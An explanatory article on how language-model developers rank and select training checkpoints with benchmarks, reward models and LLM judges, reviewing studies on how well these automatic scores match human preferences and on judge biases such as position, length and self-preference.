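# Automated evaluation and checkpoint selection in place of human judgment of each model variant

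## Checkpoints, candidates and the decisions made about them

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a language model's weights at one point in training. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers save copies at regular intervals, partly so they can resume training after a crash and partly because the last copy is not always the best. A finished project therefore leaves many slightly different models, any of which a developer could release, train further or average with others. A candidate is any model being considered for one of these uses, whether it is a checkpoint, a merged model or some other variant. Few candidates reach users, and developers now decide what to do with most of the rest using automatic scores that no person checks one by one.

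*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes building speech recognisers for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, distinguishes full trainer checkpoints from archives that keep only the weights and configuration. A full checkpoint also stores the state of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, so a run can resume exactly where it stopped. A run started from an archive begins with the saved weights but a fresh optimizer.

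### How training produces candidates

Training starts with pretraining, usually the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Everything afterwards is called post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example questions and answers, teaching it the format of a reply and the basics of following instructions. Preference fine-tuning trains it to give responses people prefer, often using a second model that scores responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

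Pretraining is so expensive that a team normally does one long run, and its candidates are successive checkpoints from that run. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model whose main pretraining phase took 794,728 update steps and was followed by several shorter phases. Before that run, the team compared 12 different mixtures of training text by training small models on 100 billion tokens of each and testing every model at intervals of about 10 billion tokens. They scored roughly 120 checkpoints to make this one decision about data.

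Fine-tuning runs are shorter, so developers launch several side by side. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the supervised stage of training the Allen Institute for AI's open model of the same name. They tried four learning rates, which set the size of each update, in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. Reinforcement learning adds more runs because, they explain, the theory is less developed and they had to find good settings by experiment. Runs can also save checkpoints very often. The reinforcement learning run in *PragReST* (2026), a project on understanding implied meaning, saves one at every update.

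An ordinary project can produce 1,000 candidates if a team does 20 fine-tuning runs, with different data and learning rates, and saves each run 50 times. If all 20 runs started from the same model, the team can also average the weights of any two candidates, which gives 499,500 possible pairs even if it only mixes them in equal proportions.

### What produces the scores

An evaluator is whatever produces a score for a candidate. The cheapest one is held-out loss, the model's error in predicting text that it did not see in training. It says little about whether answers are any good, and developers have several alternatives:

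- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring procedure, for instance a comparison of the model's final answer with an answer key.
- A reward model is a model that has learned from human or AI preferences to give a single number to a response.
- An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade a response or to choose the better of two.
- In a human preference test, people see two or more responses to the same prompt and say which is better.
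- In an A/B test, some users get the new model and others the old one, and the developer measures how the two groups behave.

The same evaluator can be used in both training and checkpoint selection. Ettinger and colleagues used an LLM judge during reinforcement learning to score open-ended chat responses between 0 and 1. *PragReST* used the judge that had supplied its training reward to choose the final checkpoint, based on questions outside the training set.

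People did much of this work at first. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired raters through a freelancing site and two labelling companies to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The team, at OpenAI, trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train summarisers. To find out how good the summarisers were, it went back to the raters. A model's score was the share of its summaries that people preferred to the one the post's own author had written. A model with 1.3 billion weights and human-feedback training scored 61%, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only had supervised training. (Some of the advantage of the feedback-trained models came from writing longer summaries. Correcting for length took about five points off.)

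Stiennon and colleagues paid for human ratings because earlier researchers had found that ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, tracked human opinion poorly. ROUGE counts overlap with a reference summary. The team also checked the raters, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says that LLM judges arrived with the chat models of 2022 and 2023, when test questions became too open-ended for an answer key. Lambert then describes a shift towards hard mathematics and coding problems and, most recently, towards professional tasks that take many steps. According to the lecture, developers now base every training decision, including which checkpoint to ship, on benchmark numbers. Lambert says that teams inside the laboratories work to raise scores on around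 50 prioritised evaluations, and reserve A/B tests and ratings from human comparisons for qualities that benchmarks cannot measure. The claim about every training decision is a generalisation. Published accounts of individual models fit it well for decisions made in the middle of training, but less well for the final choice, where people quite often overrule the numbers.

### Four decisions

Developers decide which checkpoint starts the next stage, which runs to stop, which candidates to merge, and which one to ship. People are much more involved in some of these decisions than in others.

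Teams typically choose the starting checkpoint for the next training stage using benchmarks first and researchers' judgment second. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* calls the resulting chain, in which the model selected at one stage initialises the next, a "checkpoint lineage", and notes that it lets a team evaluate each stage before paying for another. Part of the selection is automatic, since the training software keeps only the few best checkpoints from each run. For Olmo 3, the team used the evaluation suite to narrow the results of each learning-rate sweep to a shortlist, then put a series of informal "vibe-test" questions to each remaining checkpoint before choosing one. The Soofi S team used benchmarks to reject a whole phase. After a further 11,920 training steps brought no clear improvement, it started the next stage from a checkpoint saved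 before those steps.

Developers hand software the decision to stop a failing run more readily than any other decision, because runs last for days and continue while people sleep. In *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which reproduces a small GPT-2 model, a script compares held-out loss every few minutes with that of an earlier reference run at the same step. The script stops the run after three consecutive readings more than 5% above the reference, since single readings are noisy. Some reference points are interpolated estimates. Comparisons with these can raise an alert but cannot stop the run, because a bad estimate could end several days of good training.

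Teams often respond to a problem in training with a rollback, which restarts the run from an earlier checkpoint. This abandons the checkpoints saved since, so it also removes candidates. *K2-V2* (2025) reconstructs the history of its final model from the chain of checkpoints that led to it, leaving out the abandoned branches. The team let narrow spikes in the loss pass but rolled back wide ones, which it had sometimes seen harm later performance. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training a model with 375 billion weights, where a monitor restarts the run after a spike and engineers add manual rollbacks when needed. At one point the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and it got past the problem only after a rollback of another 500 steps. Some teams leave the whole decision to engineers. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a post-training project on the DeepSeek-V4 models, a dashboard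 logs measurements every 500 steps but cannot act on them. Engineers set the thresholds and decide whether to pause.

Merging means averaging the weights of several checkpoints into a new model. It takes almost no compute compared with training, so developers can make many merges and choose among them by benchmark score. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that its developers tried three averaging windows at each checkpoint during pretraining and took whichever scored best. While the learning rate was constant, this added 2 to 4 points to average accuracy over 12 benchmarks, but the gain had mostly disappeared by the end of training. Even so, the base model that went on to post-training was a merge, as was the final supervised checkpoint of Olmo 3. Merging does not always help; for the Kikuyu recogniser, an average of the top three checkpoints was no better than the best single one.

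Droste and colleagues kept their original checkpoint even though seven of their 22 merges ranked above it. The ranking used four measures, two for English and two for German. The best merge raised German accuracy from 80.10% to 80.34% but lowered English accuracy from 77.39% to 77.28%. They reasoned that no merge was better across the board.

People are least willing to give up the decision about which candidate to release. It ends in a release sign-off, in which a named person or body agrees that a model may be deployed. People still rely mostly on scores to narrow the candidates. *Paritok-4B* (2026) presents a small model that shortens the text a coding assistant has to read. Its developers compared the last five checkpoints on held-out data and found that their accuracy in deciding what to drop differed by no more than 3 points. They released step 2,000 because it was the only one that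 passed all four tests on real workloads, although the final checkpoint matched the reference texts more closely. They note that a reader who repeats the published comparison will select step 2,200 instead.

### Judging variants, choosing the rule, approving the winner

A developer who says that people oversee model selection could mean three different things. People might judge each variant themselves, by reading its answers or comparing them with another model's. They might choose the rule that software uses to judge the variants. Or they might approve the variant that the software selects.

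The team with the 1,000 candidates might decide to select the one with the highest average on a dozen benchmarks, among those that pass a safety test. Software applies this rule to every candidate, and a manager reads the winner's results and approves its release. People chose the rule and approved the winner, but nobody looked at the other 999 candidates. The phrase "human-supervised selection" would fairly describe both this process and one in which staff had read answers from every candidate.

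Choosing the rule can involve much human judgment. To build the benchmark suite for Olmo 3's base models, Ettinger and colleagues collected about 23,000 scores from 70 existing models and grouped benchmarks that ranked those models similarly. They set the cut-off for the groups by hand, moved a few tasks between them, and removed benchmarks that were too noisy to guide decisions. Every later checkpoint was then compared on the remaining tasks.

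The selection rule can also determine which candidate is chosen, even when nobody disputes the scores. In the Soofi S trials of data mixtures, the mixture labelled D06 predicted German text best, so a team that cared only about that measure would have chosen it. Droste and colleagues had decided to average each mixture's rank over four measures, again two per language, which put D01 first and D06 sixth.

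Some developers choose checkpoints by a fixed rule to keep their own judgment out of the decision, which works as long as the rule returns an answer. To avoid hand-picking a flattering checkpoint, *PragReST* commits to the one with the highest score on a held-out set and uses software to find it.

Before the trial runs for *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil-first language model, its developers wrote down what a checkpoint had to do to be eligible. Its translation scores had to stay close to those of an earlier checkpoint, it had to use tools at least as well, and it had to answer cleanly on questions about its own identity and about users in crisis. The developers would then choose the earliest eligible checkpoint within 2 points of the best chat score. No checkpoint was eligible, so the team waived one identity question that the candidates had failed, and step 700 was selected under the amended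 rule. This checkpoint passed an earlier set of automatic checks, but a manual preview found that it had fixed some failures and introduced others. The first author then chose it for release, although it had met the agreed standard against only one of its two opponents in a further comparison on previously sealed prompts.

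## Reward models as a way to rank checkpoints

A reward model lets developers score responses nobody has read, using human preferences they have already collected. They score a checkpoint by averaging the rewards for its responses to a fixed set of prompts.

### From preferences to a checkpoint's score

Each comparison in the training data consists of a prompt x, a response the annotator chose and a response the annotator rejected. Most reward models learn from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives every response a number, r(x, y), and assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their numbers:

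P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same probability as exp(r(x, y₁)) divided by the sum of exp(r(x, y₁)) and exp(r(x, y₂)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) gives the version above. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward response to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%.

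The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss, which widens the gap in favour of the responses people chose. The reward model is normally a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next token.

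Although it learned from pairs, the finished reward model can score a response on its own. A checkpoint that gives responses y₁ to yₙ to n prompts therefore gets the score

S = (1/n) × [r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(xₙ, yₙ)]

All the checkpoints have to answer the same prompts. The reward model's training loss depends only on gaps between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. We therefore can't tell whether a recipe with a reward of 3 is a better answer than legal advice with a reward of 2. When two checkpoints answer the same prompts, these arbitrary offsets cancel out, and the difference in their average scores is the average gap between their responses. If the reward model is right and the gap is 0.2 on every prompt, people will prefer the higher-scoring checkpoint's response about 55% of the time.

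The offsets don't cancel if the scores come from two different reward models, so a mean of 3.1 from one and 2.4 from the other doesn't show which checkpoint is better. The spread of the scores can also differ, since it depends on the training data, the length of training and any extra terms in the loss. For this reason, Malik and colleagues convert rewards into ranks within each prompt before averaging when they compare how different reward models score the same responses. A team that replaces its reward model halfway through a project has to rescore the old checkpoints' responses with the new one before it can tell whether later checkpoints are better.

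Besides averaging the rewards, a developer can count the prompts on which one checkpoint beats another, and the two methods sometimes disagree. If checkpoint A scores 0.1 higher than checkpoint B on 90 prompts and 2 lower on the other 10, A wins 90% of the comparisons, but B's mean is higher by 0.11. Whether to prefer A depends on how bad its answers to those 10 prompts are for users.

### How Meta chose between versions of Llama 2-Chat

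*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used reward models to choose between versions of its chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two model variants, and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict.

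The team added a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss, subtracting a number m from the gap before applying σ. The value of m was larger when the annotator had expressed a stronger preference, so the reward model had to put a significantly better response further ahead. (This is one of the extra terms that can change the spread of the scores.)

The team collected annotations in weekly batches and trained five successive versions with reinforcement learning from human feedback, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. At each iteration it produced several ablations, which are variants that differ in some part of the training recipe. To save money and time, the team first chose among these by how much reward improved according to its latest reward models, and had people assess only the major versions.

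Using the latest reward model made sense because the chat model kept changing. A reward model is less accurate on responses unlike those it was trained on, so the team collected new preferences on the newest chat model's responses before each round of tuning.

Touvron and colleagues did several things to check that the rewards still tracked human opinion:

- They asked three annotators to rate responses to a test set of helpfulness and safety prompts on a 7-point scale. Overall, higher rewards went with higher ratings.
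- They scored the models with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of open-source preference data, in case their own had drifted away from what people wanted. They had not seen any such divergence.
- They used both the new model and the previous one to generate responses for the next annotation round. The annotators were going to compare pairs anyway, so this gave the team a human comparison of the two models on new prompts at no extra cost.

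To track progress across versions, the team compared each with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. Llama 2-Chat scored higher on both from RLHF-V3 onwards when Meta's own reward models were used to judge the responses. But these reward models were trained on preferences between Llama 2-Chat responses, so their scores might well be biased towards that model. The team therefore repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, randomly swapping the order of the responses. The advantage shrank, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

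Human raters were less favorable. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. Excluding ties, it won about 53%. The prompts were different, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the judges.

The team also found a regression by reading the models' responses. RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines, although it was better overall. Until then, each version had learned only from responses sampled from the previous version. The team fixed the problem by also training on the best responses from all earlier versions. An average score over a few hundred prompts can rise while a narrow ability such as rhyming declines, particularly if few of the prompts ask for a poem.

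The agreement with the 7-point ratings is good evidence that the rewards could separate good responses from bad ones, but weaker evidence that they could separate two similar ablations. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they had rated one response significantly better. When they had rated it only negligibly better, the figure was 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since people also disagree more about similar responses.

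### Whether better test scores lead to better models

Touvron and colleagues believed that, other things being equal, any improvement in the reward model would directly improve the chat model. Later experiments suggest the relationship is more complicated, but they mostly test how useful a reward model is for training a model or picking its best response, neither of which is quite the same as ranking finished checkpoints.

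Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the most direct test on human preferences. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, measures reward models in a dozen ways, and they tested which measurements predicted the quality of a model trained with each reward model. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then scored all 128,000 responses with each of nine popular reward models. For each reward model, the response it scored highest on each prompt became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn lower rank, the same rank for all nine, became the rejected one.

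The team then trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one on each set of pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on chosen and rejected responses, without using a reward model during training. The nine copies differed only in the reward model behind their pairs. The team put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes, including votes on some unmodified Llama models.

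The table shows the outcome alongside two measurements of each reward model. Accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with a human vote between two responses. Rank correlation is how closely the reward model's ranking of 20 well-known models matched the human ranking (Spearman, out of 100).

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
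| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 93.2 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 90.5 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 76.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 69.0 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 89.2 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 88.1 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 95.5 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 76.4 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 86.0 | 1172 |

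Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 before further training, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The 95% intervals extend about 10 points either way. A reward model's size was a poor predictor of its results, and the 340-billion-parameter model came last.

Accuracy was the best predictor of the arena score. Rank correlation had almost no relationship with the arena score, and scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with it for these top reward models. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts better because it is measured on every individual preference, while a ranking of 20 models averages most of the detail away. The prediction improved when they gave more weight to a reward model's weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because training can exploit any area where the rewards are wrong.

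Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy in the table but the highest rank correlation. It would have been a poor choice for generating training data, though an excellent one for ranking those 20 models. The near-zero result for rank correlation concerns generating training data, so it should not discourage a developer who only wants to rank checkpoints.

The exact figures warrant caution. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their best measurements and the outcome, but with nine data points the usual 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. They also chose those measurements after looking at many. They tested only one base model and one training method, and they say a reward model might need different qualities for reinforcement learning.

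Malik and colleagues tested reinforcement learning the following year. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

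A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 was a good predictor of its performance in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model selects one. The team had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard evaluations, then used each of 113 reward models to select a response. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. *RM-Bench* (2024) had earlier found a similar link for code and mathematics.

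Benchmark scores predicted the results much less well for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward model scores new responses throughout training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and had learned from prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but all nine produced models averaging between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these models came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. Very bad reward models did make the trained model worse. One that had been trained on deliberately reversed preferences scored 6.1 on the benchmark and brought the average down to 38.0.

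The highest-scoring reward model in the experiment, at 72.9, was built on Llama 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. It was also the best of the 17 at best-of-N sampling, but the model trained with it averaged 54.5, barely above the starting point. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model used for PPO should share a lineage with the model it is used to train. They found the same pattern when they scored the reward models on other benchmarks. They advise applying the recipe of a top reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

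More recent work has not found a measurement that fixes this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some reward errors matter more than others in reinforcement learning, and proposes "harm-aware" versions of accuracy that account for this. These were generally better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would improve a language model most, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) validates its benchmark partly by comparing its scores with best-of-N and PPO results, using a small language model of 0.5 billion parameters so that differences in the outcome come mainly from the reward model.

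These experiments support using benchmark accuracy to rule out bad reward models, but not to choose among good ones for training. Training hard against any reward model also causes overoptimisation. Selecting finished checkpoints is more like best-of-N sampling than like training, because the candidates already exist and the reward model only has to compare them.

### From single responses to whole checkpoints

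Best-of-N sampling compares individual responses, whereas ranking checkpoints compares average scores. Averaging helps if the reward model's mistakes affect both checkpoints equally, but not if they mostly favour one.

A reward model that agrees with people more often can still be worse at ranking checkpoints if its errors favour one of them. Suppose people prefer checkpoint A's response on 600 of 1,000 prompts and checkpoint B's on the other 400. A reward model that agrees with people 60% of the time, whichever checkpoint they prefer, picks A on 360 of the 600 prompts and 160 of the 400, so A correctly wins by 520 to 480. A second reward model, biased towards B's style, agrees with people on 360 of the 600 prompts where they prefer A and 360 of the 400 where they prefer B. It is right 72% of the time, but it picks A on only 400 prompts (360 plus 40), so A loses by 400 to 600. Adding more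 prompts of the same kind would only make this wrong result look more certain.

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) measured how well automatic evaluators rank whole models. They used eight reward models and 40 LLM judges (ten language models, each prompted in four ways) to score 63 models' responses to 500 difficult prompts. They compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

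Three reward models of about 8 billion parameters reached Kendall's tau values of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.82 using the mean reward, matching much larger language models. Without ties, a tau of 0.80 means the two rankings put 90% of model pairs in the same order. These figures slightly overstate the evaluators' performance because Gera and colleagues list each evaluator's best result from several ways of combining its scores.

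ArmoRM, which scored 0.80, was also one of the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues tested, and in their test it agreed with only 60.6% of human votes on individual responses. An evaluator can misjudge two in five responses and still rank models well if its errors mostly cancel out.

An evaluator's accuracy on single responses did not reliably predict how well it ranked models. Gera and colleagues found that evaluators with higher RewardBench scores were not always better at ranking. They give uneven errors as a reason to expect this, and add that developers of newer reward models may have overfitted them to RewardBench. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found a similar mismatch among language models used as evaluators. The order of these evaluators changed substantially between tests of individual responses and tests of whole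 models, even when both used the same human judgments.

One known source of uneven errors is the base model a reward model was built from. Malik and colleagues gave reward models responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that each group of reward models slightly favoured responses from its own base model or family. This bias probably matters little for two checkpoints from the same run, since both would benefit about equally, but it matters more if one candidate has a different base model or was trained on another model's responses. The same bias led Meta to bring in GPT-4.

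The wording of the prompts can also affect a ranking. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a reward model ranks four responses in the same order after the prompt is paraphrased. It reports this separately from accuracy, because a reward model can find the best response every time and still change the order of the others. A developer could test checkpoints the same way, by paraphrasing the fixed prompt set and seeing whether the top-ranked checkpoint changes.

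The main reason to doubt that the good results in *JuStRank* apply to checkpoints is that its 63 models came from many developers and differed widely in quality. Candidates from a single project are much closer in quality. The best and worst of the nine models that Frick and colleagues trained were only 44 arena points apart, which means users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Successive checkpoints from one run will often be even closer.

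The direct evidence on close comparisons comes from LLM judges. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found that every evaluator they tested had worryingly low agreement with human judgments when the models performed similarly. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* also reports a sharp decline for models of similar quality. Reward models may not behave exactly the same way, but Meta's 54.7% on near-identical responses suggests that they have the same difficulty.

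A developer who is still collecting preferences can check whether a reward model ranks checkpoints as people do, using the procedure Meta already had for catching regressions. Each annotation round produces human votes between the new model and the old one. After several rounds, the developer can count how often the reward model's mean score ranked the two models in the same order as people did.

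## Language models as judges of checkpoints

Developers can start using an LLM judge sooner than a reward model because the judge needs no preference data or training. They give an existing language model instructions and a checkpoint's responses, then collect its verdicts. They can change the criteria by editing the prompt. However, the judge has not been trained to predict human choices, so developers must check separately how well its verdicts match them.

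### From a prompt to a win rate

A judge's prompt usually contains the user's question, one or more responses, and a rubric of grading criteria. *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* (Xu, Li and Salas, 2026) describes choosing between fine-tuned checkpoints of a model that answers questions about images. Its rubric covers relevance, factual accuracy, clarity, the handling of unsupported requests, and invented details. It puts support from the image ahead of style, since a fluent answer could otherwise beat a correct one. When a question has a known answer, the developer can include it in the prompt as a reference answer, so that the judge can compare the response with it instead of solving the problem. The prompt also specifies an output format that software can read, such as a short explanation and a one-word verdict.

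In single-score grading, the judge sees one response at a time and gives it a number or a pass/fail verdict. The checkpoint's score is the average of those numbers or the share of passes. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two checkpoints' responses to the same question and picks the better one. Xu, Li and Salas also use listwise grading, in which the judge ranks responses from four to six checkpoints at once.

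Pairwise verdicts can depend on which response comes first, so developers often run each comparison twice, swapping the order. They count a win only if the judge picks the same response both times, and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. The win rate is the number of wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of prompts. If a new checkpoint wins in both orders on 180 of 500 prompts, loses in both on 150, and gets contradictory verdicts on the other 170, its win rate is (180 + 85) / 500, or 53%.

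### Single scores and close checkpoints

Single scores are good enough for discarding weak checkpoints but often can't separate the strong ones. Xu, Li and Salas describe a question about a receipt whose correct answer was $15.12. The judge gave inconsistent scores to correct answers that differed only in wording. Wrong answers often got 0.40 to 0.55, while good answers to other questions got around 0.9.

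One likely reason is that the judge grades each response without seeing the others, so nothing ensures that it applies the same standard to all of them. Scores also cluster near the top of the scale. When every checkpoint correctly identified the subject of a clear image, two of them scored 0.94 and 0.91, although the answers differed in how much they explained.

To see how much this mattered, the team repeatedly ranked the checkpoints on subsets of 500 to 800 of about 2,400 questions. They measured how consistently the same checkpoint came first and got 0.38 with average single scores, 0.82 with listwise ranking and 0.89 with pairwise comparison. The pairwise figure is somewhat inflated because only the leading candidates reached that stage.

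Comparing responses side by side also widened the gaps between checkpoints. The checkpoint from step 2,000 had a 54% win rate against the one from step 8,000 under single-score grading, and 63% under listwise grading. With 500 questions, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 4 points either way, so the 54% result could be chance, but the 63% result almost certainly isn't.

A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a judge that always picked the longest response would also be very consistent. Xu, Li and Salas state that their full procedure agreed best with human judgment, but they give no figures. They give stronger evidence that the test questions matter. After they removed images whose text even people couldn't read, the share of checkpoint pairs that changed order between subsets fell from 32.5% to 11.2%.

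### Agreement with people

Some studies report very high agreement between model judges and people, mostly on fairly simple questions. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) started with 37 general-purpose language models and five prompt styles. The judges gave yes/no verdicts, for example on whether a response encouraged harm, revealed personal information, or matched a reference answer. After dropping models that couldn't produce readable verdicts or did badly on a sample, the researchers tested 12 with three prompts on all 534 items.

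The researchers measured agreement using the F1 score, which for harmful content combines the share of flagged responses that were harmful with the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.96, with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. Several open models with 32 billion parameters or more also did well. When they repeated the tests five times, every judge gave the same verdicts at least 95.5% of the time.

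These results are encouraging for screening out bad responses, but they are less informative about choosing between two good checkpoints, because the judges never had to decide which of two acceptable answers was better. One person labelled all the items, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Biskupski and Kleber also tested a second-level judge by giving models their own verdicts and explanations and asking them to correct any mistakes. This made nearly all the results worse. GPT-4o lost only 0.01, while some smaller models lost much more. A developer who wants to check the judge therefore needs something other than the same model reviewing its own output.

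Choosing one judge for every purpose is also hard. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges, including newer models such as GPT-5.4, on three benchmarks. Eleven moved four or more places in the rankings between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on all of them.

Simple juries of several judges, an obvious response to this, have had mixed results. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Kendall's tau to compare ten judges' scores with human scores on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents. On whether the documents supported an answer, averaging all ten judges gave a tau of 0.58, worse than the best single judge's 0.63. These values are for individual responses, so they aren't comparable with those in *JuStRank*, which ranked whole models.

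Li and colleagues did better by choosing a different jury for each response. They trained a small model for each judge to predict, from features such as length and vocabulary, when that judge would agree with people. The system then averaged the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable, giving more weight to those with higher predicted reliability, and reached 0.68. The improvement depends on having human scores to learn from, and it carried over only partly to new subject areas.

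*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is less favourable to juries. In one version of its data, the median verdict of three LLM judges was never more accurate than the best single judge, and on one dataset it was 12.8 points less accurate. The comparison favours the single judge somewhat, because the researchers picked it using the same data. But the jurors also shared mistakes. In 73 of the 84 cases where a specialised decision model was confidently wrong, the jury gave the same wrong answer.

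Averaging removes only the errors that differ between judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes this point about juries and order swapping, and gives an example of a bias that judges share. Their ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same responses did not.

### Order, length and self-preference

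*Reliability without Validity* showed every pair in both orders and measured order bias as the difference between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to one position. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which picked one position about 69% of the time. If a developer always put the new checkpoint in that position, the checkpoint could win about 69% of comparisons against an equally good opponent.

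Judges differ in which position they favour. *WARP* (2026) found that its five judges tended to prefer whichever answer came first, whereas in *BayesJudge* (2026) Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly favoured the second. The order affected its verdict on 908 pairs, and on 794 of those it chose whichever response came second both times.

The usual correction is to swap the order of the responses and judge them again, which stops a checkpoint from gaining an advantage from its position but doesn't help the judge tell the responses apart. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked judges which of two passages was more relevant to a search. Contradictory verdicts produced ties on roughly 24% to 45% of pairs, and ties were more common when the passages were closer in quality. When a judge picked the same passage twice, it was right more than 85% of the time. A developer comparing successive checkpoints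 should therefore expect many ties, and may need far more prompts to get a clear result.

Length bias also varies between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judges preferred responses padded with filler. Three judges did, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. All the judges correctly favoured longer responses when the shorter one was incomplete.

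Developers usually correct for length with a length-controlled win rate, described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026). They fit a regression that predicts the judge's preferences partly from the difference in length, then recalculate the win rate without the length term. This estimates how often a checkpoint would win if both responses were equally long. The correction brought automatic rankings closer to those from human votes on Chatbot Arena. But it could hide a real improvement if a new checkpoint writes longer responses because it has stopped leaving things out.

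Researchers disagree about the extent of self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own responses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured it on medical questions by comparing each judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, and seven still did without the rubric.

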